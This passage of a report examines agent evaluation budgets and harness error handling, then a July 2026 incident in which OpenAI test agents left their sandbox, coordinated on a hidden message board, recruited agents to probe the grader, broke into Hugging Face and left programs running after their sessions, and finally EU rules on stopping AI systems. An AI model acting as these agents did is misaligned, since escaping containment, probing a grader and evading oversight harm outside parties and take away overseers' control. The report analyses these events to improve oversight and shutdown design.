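The method behind these figures also favors the agents. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's detailed paper, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. The first version resembles Pass@k with a perfect gate. This is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked,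 but less realistic for writing a report that nobody can mark instantly. McFadyen and colleagues also reran any run in which a single model request took more than 90 minutes, whereas such a delay would have scored zero in PAST-Bench.

Results at a low budget can be misleading too. In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in the forum thread *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that METR's cost figures show what an agent has achieved if someone cuts it off early. An agent set up for a small budget might do better. The same caution applies to UK AISI's curves, which track success over long runs. Telling the agent its budget might close some of this gap, although the experiments with countdown messages gave mixed results.

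### How Inspect treats limits and errors

UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, is free to use and popular with other evaluators, so its default settings affect many published scores. METR switched to it from its own software, Vivaria, in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the two on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while OpenAI's o3 had one of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. The margins of error are much wider than these differences, and on METR's newer set of tasks, o3's results in the two were almost equal.

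Larger differences between harnesses can change a model's score substantially. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in nine harnesses on 23 benchmarks. Its average score for correct answers ranged from about 0.42 in the worst harness to 0.77 in the best.

Inspect treats limits and errors differently. If a run reaches a limit, Inspect grades whatever the agent has produced, which UK AISI says nearly always counts as incorrect. An error, such as a server failure, normally leaves the run without a grade. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes the main settings, which would have these effects on the 100 runs in the first example:

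| Setting | What happens to the 8 crashes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The first crash stops the whole evaluation | None until someone resumes it |
| Accept errors in up to 10% of runs | They stay ungraded | 65.2% |
| Grade runs with errors | Inspect grades the unfinished work | 60%, if all eight fail |
| Retry after an error | The tasks run again | About 65%, if all eight finish |

The 10 timeouts count as failures in every row. An evaluator could reach 73.2% only by deliberately removing them.

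Retries can inflate a score if the agent causes the errors. Suppose a bug in the agent crashes half of its tries at a task, and the agent passes whenever it avoids the bug. It passes 50% of the time without retries and 93.8% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴) with up to three, although a user would still see it crash in half of its tries. Inspect records the errors that led to each retry, and UK AISI advises evaluators to check whether the results of retried runs differ noticeably from the others.

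When an evaluator runs a group of evaluations as a set, Inspect automatically retries those that fail, up to ten times by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*. If some runs hang, this can create an endless cycle in which someone kills the program, Inspect restarts the same runs, and they hang again. Evaluators can break the cycle by having Inspect record the hung runs as final errors. They can also limit how many runs are closed this way, so that a provider outage doesn't end most of the evaluation. To avoid repeating long runs from the beginning, they can save the state at intervals, by default every 500,000 tokens, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*.

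By default, Inspect doesn't treat a model's refusal to do a task as an error, so it grades the refusal like any other result. Evaluators can also choose to count refusals as errors, but if they then leave errors ungraded, an agent that refuses every difficult task would score higher.

The rules may also change between versions. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists a 31 October 2026 fix for agents that run inside a sandbox but send their requests through Inspect. If such an agent reaches its own limit, the new version ends only that agent, not the whole run. An evaluation with several agents could therefore get a different score after an update, even with identical settings.

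### What a report must state

UK AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a tight budget. Xu and colleagues also want to know how often each model hit the limit on reply length. The cases above suggest that another team would need the following to reproduce a score:

- the exact model, provider and reasoning setting, and the harness with its version number
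- the tasks, including any that the evaluators left out
- every limit, with an explanation of what counts as a step, which tokens count, and whether helpers share the budget
- what ends a run, how many answers the agent may submit, and whether it learns if they are correct
- the number of runs with each end reason, and how each kind affects the score
- the rules for retrying requests and rerunning tasks, and how many reruns took place
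- the number of runs per task and the result of each one

Evaluators should also show that the limits are high enough. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends having a capable model attempt the task and measuring how many turns, tokens and seconds it takes. The guide notes that some models write a plan in one turn and act on it in the next, so a limit on turns is stricter for them.

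For the first example, part of the report might read: "We ran each of 100 tasks once, with a limit of two hours. The agent passed 60 tasks and failed 22. Another 10 runs reached the time limit, and 8 crashed because of server faults. We left out the crashes, which gives a pass rate of 65.2%." Readers who prefer a different rule can calculate 60% or 73.2%. They can't calculate Pass@3 or Pass^3, which would require at least three runs of each task.

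## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: impossible tasks, long runs and a late stop

The limits in a benchmark also determine how long an agent keeps working on a task it can't solve. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that no model had ever solved, and some had budgets that lasted for days. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, 22 days after a security alert first pointed to it.

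Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers what the agents did and how the company responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by three outside researchers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free model use worth about $400,000.

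The outside investigation covered events only up to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the account of who stopped what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it withheld the exact size of the agents' budgets. The investigators could not run the main model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, to read them. They caught several of its errors and expect that they missed others.

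### Tens of thousands of runs

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the *flag*. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards and gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its customers can use, to measure the most a model could do.

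On 7 July, OpenAI's researchers began launching tens of thousands of runs with various models and budgets. Each run was meant to have one agent, one task and no contact with other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents found a way to leave each other messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used a shared message board and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

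The board also let agents get around the limits on individual runs. The agent that started the board later encountered another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second continued the work and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents. Each run still had its own limit, but no limit covered their combined work, as also happens when sub-agents have separate limits.

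### What the 198 unsolved tasks show

No OpenAI model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), though some of these may be very hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, can't be solved in the intended way. If they are right, models must have given correct answers to some of those tasks. This was possible because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag and not how the agent had obtained it.

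Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to use the board.

These figures make it likely that unsolved tasks and long runs contributed to the incident, but they don't separate the two effects. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and its run ends. An agent with an impossible task may continue until its budget runs out, so it has more time to find the board even if it is no more willing to break the rules.

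The link with reasoning effort is better evidence of a cause, because OpenAI, not the agents, set the effort. If OpenAI set it without regard to the task, the larger budgets probably increased participation. They may simply have given agents more time, or agents may have turned to riskier methods after the ordinary ones failed. Comparing the number of agents that joined per million tokens at each budget would help distinguish these explanations. A constant rate would suggest that time alone was responsible.

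The agents also influenced each other, so the 1,200 participants are not independent cases. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined it.

Having an unsolved task was not enough to make an agent join the board. If there were at least 20,000 runs, spread evenly over the tasks, at least about 4,400 of them had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. Even if every agent on the board came from that group, most of the group did not join. The investigators' transcripts come almost entirely from agents that had contact with the board, so they can't show how the others differed. Researchers could test the effect of broken tasks directly by giving agents working and broken versions of the same tasks, with the same budgets.

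### Continuing after finding the answer

Many agents did not stop after they had the correct flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most had worked out the flag without solving the task. They had read ExploitGym's paper and believed that the grader would also check their method. Some continued the attack for days, mainly to learn how to pass this check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks.

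The grader therefore had a serious false-accept problem, and the agents' wrong belief about it made their runs longer. Telling them the truth would have shortened the runs but produced false passes. A grader that checked the method would have given more accurate scores, though agents given impossible tasks would still have had no way to pass.

Broken tasks had also caused problems in training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and eventually tried to get around the restriction. OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure that every task in a very large training run works as intended. In some cases, an agent went outside its permitted tools and received a reward for the result, which made similar behaviour more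 likely later.

### Recruiting agents that were about to run out

Agents on the board wanted to find out how the grader worked, but some of their experiments could crash an agent's run or ruin its task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer for these experiments.

One agent had promised to take part but wanted to wait. A recruiter told it that it had no score left to lose, because it had already seen the flag, and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent eventually reasoned that it should keep its promise, but the investigators could not confirm that it did. Another volunteer tried something that could crash its run and never reported back. Other agents soon warned everyone not to repeat the test.

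A small remaining budget didn't explain every risk the agents took. One agent agreed to end its run for an experiment while it still had a very large budget. Another removed its experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the experiment more likely to ruin its task than to help. Wijk and colleagues collected such cases but did not compare how often agents took risks at different budget levels.

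Still, the recruiters' argument points to a weakness in relying on scores to control behaviour. An agent that is unlikely to pass has little to lose by ruining its run, so the threat of failure has little effect on it. The chance of passing falls towards zero as the budget runs out, and it may be close to zero from the start for an agent that believes its task is impossible. A harness could reduce the risk by allowing only submission and clean-up actions in the last part of a budget, provided the agent can't get around that restriction as well.

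### When runs end but their effects continue

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The agents had not mentioned that their budgets were about to run out, so Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the runs, but they don't know what it was. The shutdown can't have been a deliberate response to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not discover its agents' role until 20 July.

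Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards. Ending the runs probably caused much of the drop, but the agents had also found little in Hugging Face's systems that helped them with the grader, so some may have become less active anyway. The remaining agents continued for more than a day. OpenAI's timeline includes further intrusions up to 13 July, when Hugging Face locked the agents out.

The lockout worked without any access to the runs. It took away what the agents were using but left them running. One agent thought the service might be down for maintenance and decided to wait for it to come back.

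Some effects outlasted the runs that caused them. A few agents left behind small programs that sent information to the board after the agents had submitted their answers. Messages and files also stayed on the board, where a later group of agents found them after 13 July and adopted some of the first group's habits. On 19 July, agents in a separate run with a different model found material from earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services.

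Erasing agents' messages also doesn't erase what a model learned in training. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected service on 5 and 6 July, but agents using the research model set up a new one on 8 July. OpenAI had trained that model while agents were using such boards, and it thinks this training probably made the idea of setting one up more obvious to the agents.

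### From the first warning to the last shutdown

The table shows the main events that bear on stopping the runs. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
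| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes a shared service fail; responders find that agents had gained control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping active ExploitGym runs |
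| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new ExploitGym runs and connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the research model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same family |

The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but according to the report's list of events, responders stopped runs on the evening of 19 July.

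### Who could stop the runs, and on what signal

By 27 June, the responders had traced the activity to agents that were using a message board and reaching off-limits parts of the network. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, whereas Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a decision by the staff. The difference matters because someone who gives advice may not have the authority to stop a test. OpenAI's report doesn't name anyone who could have overruled the staff, and it gives no reason for the advice. One possible reason is that a test of hacking skills naturally produces activity that looks like hacking, which may have made the alert seem less alarming.

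A broken service alerted responders on 5 July. They took it offline, fixed the weakness they had found and built a replacement. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although one team had seen such activity in May and the responders had identified it on 27 June. The repairs did not address why the agents had attacked the service. When the tests restarted two days later, new agents received new budgets and many of the same unsolved tasks.

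Even after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. OpenAI's timeline lists eight more actions by agents in that time, including the creation of a new administrator account.

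OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now uses software to check the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff are on call around the clock for the most severe alerts, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and on a protocol for who may pause or end a run and who must approve a restart.

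The deadline is useful, but the change in the default probably matters more. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a similar run should pause unless someone shows that the alert is false. A pause does little harm if the harness has saved the work, so pausing can be worthwhile even when most alerts turn out to be harmless.

The staff time needed depends on how many alerts there are. Suppose the software wrongly flags one run in a thousand. A test with 20,000 runs would then produce 20 false alarms, which would take ten hours to review at 30 minutes each. If that happened every week, staff might start dismissing alerts too quickly.

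OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight, after studying exactly what these agents did. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a broader criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi said that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as the agent gains new abilities. Each such change should therefore lead to a new decision about whether to continue. Under this policy, an agent's first unexpected contact with the internet would have been a reason to pause, whatever its remaining budget.

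### What "all runs stopped" required

Stopping the test took ten days, counting from the first stops on 19 July to the last shutdown on 29 July. OpenAI had to deal with several things besides the active runs:

- **New runs.** Researchers could have launched the test again, so OpenAI blocked it and removed it from the list of available evaluations.
- **Other work with the same model.** The research model and its relatives were also in use outside ExploitGym, including in training.
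- **Programs and accounts.** Responders ended six groups of programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.
- **Outside systems.** Agents had stored files and passwords on other companies' services, where OpenAI could not simply delete or replace everything itself.

The 23 July report that the whole model family had shut down was wrong because one little-used version was still running. Such a report is reliable only if it is based on a complete list of runs. Checking computing use and network traffic can reveal runs missing from the list. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt runs across the company by type of work, agent or test.

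In an emergency like this, a controlled stop means cutting off the agents immediately but keeping a copy of what they leave behind. Responders preserved the files from an outside account the agents had used, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among them. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of these after the attack. That confirmation was one of the first signs that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If the responders had wiped everything at once, they might have taken longer to make the connection.

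### The case for persistence

OpenAI argues that AI models must be able to work persistently for long periods to solve complex problems. UK AISI found that agents solved some hacking tasks only with budgets of tens of millions of tokens, so a safety test that lets agents quit early could make a dangerous model look harmless. Lin, Wang and colleagues found that agents can also be wrong about what is impossible.

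OpenAI also argues that the behaviour depends heavily on the harness. After the incident, it built a test of how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, agents with the harness and instructions from its Codex product did this less than 1% as often as agents with the short, general instructions that OpenAI uses for research models.

This is a large reduction, but OpenAI writes that the rate "can" fall this far, which suggests that it didn't always do so. The harness and the instructions changed together, so the result doesn't show which caused the reduction. The report also gives no absolute rate. If 5% of agents misbehaved at baseline, a test with 20,000 runs would have 1,000 such agents, and a reduction to 1% of that would leave 10. In July, a single agent started the main board that about 1,200 agents eventually used, so even a few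 misbehaving agents could matter if they can contact others. A harness that discourages hacking may also be unsuitable for measuring how well a model can hack.

In October 2026, OpenAI suggested that "benign" over-persistence might explain two later cases in which agents weakened its monitoring, but it said it had no satisfying explanation yet (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

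### A legitimate way to give up

OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the main causes of the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. The agent that started the main board had a good reason to give up. It had concluded that its task could not be solved as intended, because the program never used the output of the flawed code. A person could have checked that claim, but the agent had nowhere to send it. Instead, it posted the board's first message, asking other agents for help.

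The agents also had no obvious way to report what other agents were doing. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. Some agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

A harness could let an agent end its run by declaring the task impossible and giving its reasons. The harness would record a separate end reason for these runs, distinct from success and from running out of budget. A benchmark could still count them as failures, as benchmarks generally do with runs that end without an answer.

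It is difficult to get agents to use the option to give up. Suppose training gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for anything else. An agent that tries to maximise its score then gains nothing by giving up, as long as it has any chance of passing, honestly or not. If giving up earns g points, the agent does better to give up whenever its chance of passing is below g. With g = 0.1, it would abandon a task it had a 3% chance of passing. That is sensible if the task is broken, but the agent would also abandon very hard tasks that it might occasionally solve, which are often the ones evaluators most want to measure. If it thinks cheating has a 20% chance of success, it would still do better to cheat. The option therefore works only alongside measures that make cheating score less, on average, than giving up.

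Nobody has reported testing such an exit on ExploitGym. Offering one might not help much on its own. In search experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, a stopping rule worked well only when the harness enforced it.

For a large test, the harness could pause a run when its agent reports that the task is impossible and send the agent's reasons to a reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the evaluators can remove the task. Otherwise, the run can resume with the rest of its budget. With 20,000 runs spread over 898 tasks, each task has about 22 runs, so one confirmed report could end about 21 other hopeless runs. Reviewers would need to examine each task only once. Some claims would still be hard to settle, because failing to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists.

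Removing all 198 unsolved tasks would be simpler, but it would also remove hard tasks that a future model might solve. The action plan in OpenAI's technical report includes training models to be more honest about uncertainty and failure, but it does not include a way for an agent to end a task it believes is impossible.

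## The legal duty to provide a stop: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

At OpenAI, company policy determined who could stop a run and when, but European law will soon require that people be able to stop some AI systems. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules on human oversight cover *high-risk* systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", which amounts to a controlled stop.

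The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a simple system needs less. It also requires that people be able to "intervene in" the system's operation "or" interrupt it. On a literal reading, a provider might offer some other kind of intervention instead of a stop, but it would struggle to show that people can effectively oversee a system they can't stop. The article sets no time limit for the halt and does not define a safe state.

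The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider can build the stop into the system if technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a company that sells a recruitment agent could include a stop button and tell employers how to disable the agent's accounts.

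Article 14 gives people the means to stop a system. Under Article 26 of the Act, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At OpenAI, it was unclear whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the test. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

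### Which systems the duty covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of how it is used. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, a copy of the official list, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only certain uses in each area count, and the Act exempts some minor tasks. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness would normally be high-risk, but the list excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

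According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system is also high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside body's assessment before it goes on sale.

Most coding agents fit neither description. The accounting agent with the $50,000 bill, the DN42 agent and the agents in OpenAI's test would probably not have been high-risk either. But an employer that turned a general-purpose agent into a tool for ranking applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which revised the Act and is reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, exempts the original provider if it had clearly ruled out such a change. The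 employer might then have to provide a stop for a harness it does not fully understand.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

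Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider has sold one unit by then, it can keep selling identical ones. Agents may lose this exemption quickly because developers often replace the model or rewrite the harness, but it is unclear how large a change must be to count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

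Under the 2026 regulation, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit duties such as those in Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers had to decide how to stop dangerous machines safely long before there were AI agents. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robots:

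- **Category 0** cuts the power at once.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop a machine. If a robot's gripper needs power to hold a heavy part, a category 0 stop could drop the part on someone. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a guide from a maker of motor controls, explains that a risk assessment of the machine must determine the stop category. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it can't leave dangerous parts under power.

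A category 2 stop suits short interruptions. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, describes robots that stand still with the power on when a sensor detects a worker nearby. The control system monitors the standstill, and any movement triggers an immediate stop. The robot may resume by itself once the area is clear.

### Stopping halfway through a database migration

Article 14 does not mention these categories, but they help show what a safe state could mean for an agent. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 job applicants' records from an old database to a new one in batches of 500. It copies each batch, checks the copies and deletes the originals. Someone presses Stop when the agent has finished ten batches and copied 200 records of the eleventh.

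| Category | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop kills the agent's processes and cancels its database access at once | 200 records are in both databases, and no note explains why |
| 1 | The harness finishes the eleventh batch, notes where it stopped, and then closes the agent and cancels its access | Every record is in one place, and the agent can't change anything |
| 2 | The harness finishes the batch and pauses, leaving the agent's access in place | Work can resume quickly, but the agent could still change records |

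The database can make a category 0 stop less harmful. Many databases support *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. If the agent copies each batch in one transaction, the new database will discard the 200 copies when the connection breaks. But if the stop comes between the copying and the deletion, all 500 records in the batch will be in both databases.

Even the category 1 stop may not leave a safe state, because it leaves 5,500 records in the new database and 4,500 in the old one. If the recruitment software reads only one of them, it will miss about half the applicants. The harness could move the finished batches back, but that might take as long as moving them did.

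It would be better to keep all the originals until the whole copy has passed its checks. A stop during the copying would then leave the old database complete, so even a category 0 stop would be fairly safe. Whether a stop is safe therefore depends partly on how the developers arranged the work beforehand.

A category 2 stop also needs something like the robot's standstill monitor. A separate program could watch for changes made through the agent's account and revoke the agent's access if it detects any.

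### Copies and restarts

Article 14 requires a way to halt "the system", so stopping one of twenty copies of an agent is presumably not enough. But it does not mention copies or helper agents. The European Union's machinery regulation is more specific. It requires the stop controls of machines that work together to stop all related equipment as well, if its continued operation could be dangerous. An equivalent stop for an agent would also halt its copies, its helpers and any commands they have started, which Joshi's tests showed a stop can miss. Such a stop would need a reliable list of what is running, which OpenAI lacked in July 2026.

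A stopped agent may also start again. A *scheduler*, a program that starts jobs at set times or restarts them after a crash, may treat a deliberate stop as a crash, as Temporal does when someone kills a worker. Article 14 has no rule about restarts, but a stop that lasts only a minute would hardly serve the article's purpose.

Under the machinery regulation, a machine's stop control must take priority over its start controls. An emergency stop stays in force until someone releases it, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. But the regulation lets automatic machines restart on their own after a stoppage if this creates no danger. A harness could follow the stricter emergency rule by recording the stop in a separate database. The scheduler would check that record before every start, and only an authorised person could clear it.

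### Actions that a stop comes too late to prevent

If a recruitment agent has wrongly rejected 300 applicants, halting it prevents further rejections but doesn't undo the first 300. Article 14 separately requires that people can override or reverse a system's output, so the employer could reopen the applications, though some applicants may have taken other jobs by then.

Speed makes this worse. Suppose twenty copies of the agent each reject one applicant every five seconds, or four a second in total. If a person needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and press Stop, the agents will send another 120 rejections. One person spending two minutes on each would need four hours to review them. At that rate, 480 people would have to work at once to review every rejection as it happened.

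Article 14 requires effective oversight while a system is in use but does not require a person to watch every action. An employer could hold each rejection for an hour before sending it, which would leave time to stop it. The harness could also stop the agents automatically if, say, the rejection rate suddenly doubled. This check would still miss a fault that rejected the wrong people without changing the overall rate.

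The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This check can prevent a wrong action that a stop button would only interrupt. But it is much slower, so it suits rare, serious decisions better than thousands of routine ones.

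### A stop that does not depend on the model

In tests, AI models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the stop must work without the model's cooperation. Article 14 does not state this directly, but a person can't reliably interrupt a system that can block the attempt.

In a controlled stop, ordinary code in the harness should therefore do the clean-up within a fixed time. If the harness instead asks the model to finish the migration batch and then close, the model decides when the run ends. If the clean-up has not finished after, say, 30 seconds, a separate system that the agent can't change should cancel the agent's access. The stop then begins as category 1 and falls back on category 0. The fallback may leave a batch half finished, but it works even if the harness has failed.

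The machinery regulation applies a similar principle. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. It also prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a danger, including changes the machine makes as it learns. Emergency stops must supplement other safeguards, not replace them. An agent that could delete the applicant database in one step needs restricted access as well as a stop button.

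### Voluntary guidance on limits

Non-binding guidance can cover agents that the Act leaves out. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA, the government agency that published it, calls for meaningful human control but acknowledges that continuous oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". According to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the ministry MDDI, organisations should assess the risks in advance, choose suitable uses and limit agents' powers. For example, an agent that can only draft rejections does less harm before it is stopped than one that can send them.

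Amazon's cloud company is more specific about when a run should end. AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* advises developers to declare these limits before deployment:

- a maximum duration
- a token budget
- a memory allocation
- termination triggers, meaning conditions under which continuing has become pointless

Developers should also define what counts as success. Long jobs should save their state and pause at set points, such as after planning and after each major phase, so that someone or something can decide whether to continue, change or end them.

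AWS also recommends that an agent pass its remaining budget to any helpers it starts, but does not explain how to divide it. If an agent has used 400,000 of its 1 million tokens and gives each of three helpers the full remaining 600,000, the total could reach 2.2 million. A shared budget like Docker's, or a separate portion for each helper, would prevent this. One suggested method is to put the budget in the helper's instructions, but like a countdown, this would not enforce it.

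AWS also suggests loosening specifications that never take effect, which could weaken a safety limit. That may make sense for saving computing resources, the purpose of this guidance, but a ceiling meant to catch rare runaways should almost never take effect. Loosening it for that reason would let the next runaway use more resources before the ceiling stops it.

Article 14, Singapore's framework and the AWS guidance do not specify how long a stop may take or what counts as a safe state for half-finished software work. Article 14 and the AWS guidance also do not specify who may restart a stopped agent or how to prove that every copy has stopped. A provider could therefore follow the AWS advice on duration and tokens, and its stop could still leave applicants' records split between two databases.

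More detailed rules may follow, because the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request technical standards for high-risk systems and to issue guidelines on requirements that include Article 14. It also lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that can be used to define which systems an assessment body is qualified to examine. Providers will need the standards well before December 2027 to build and test their stops in time.
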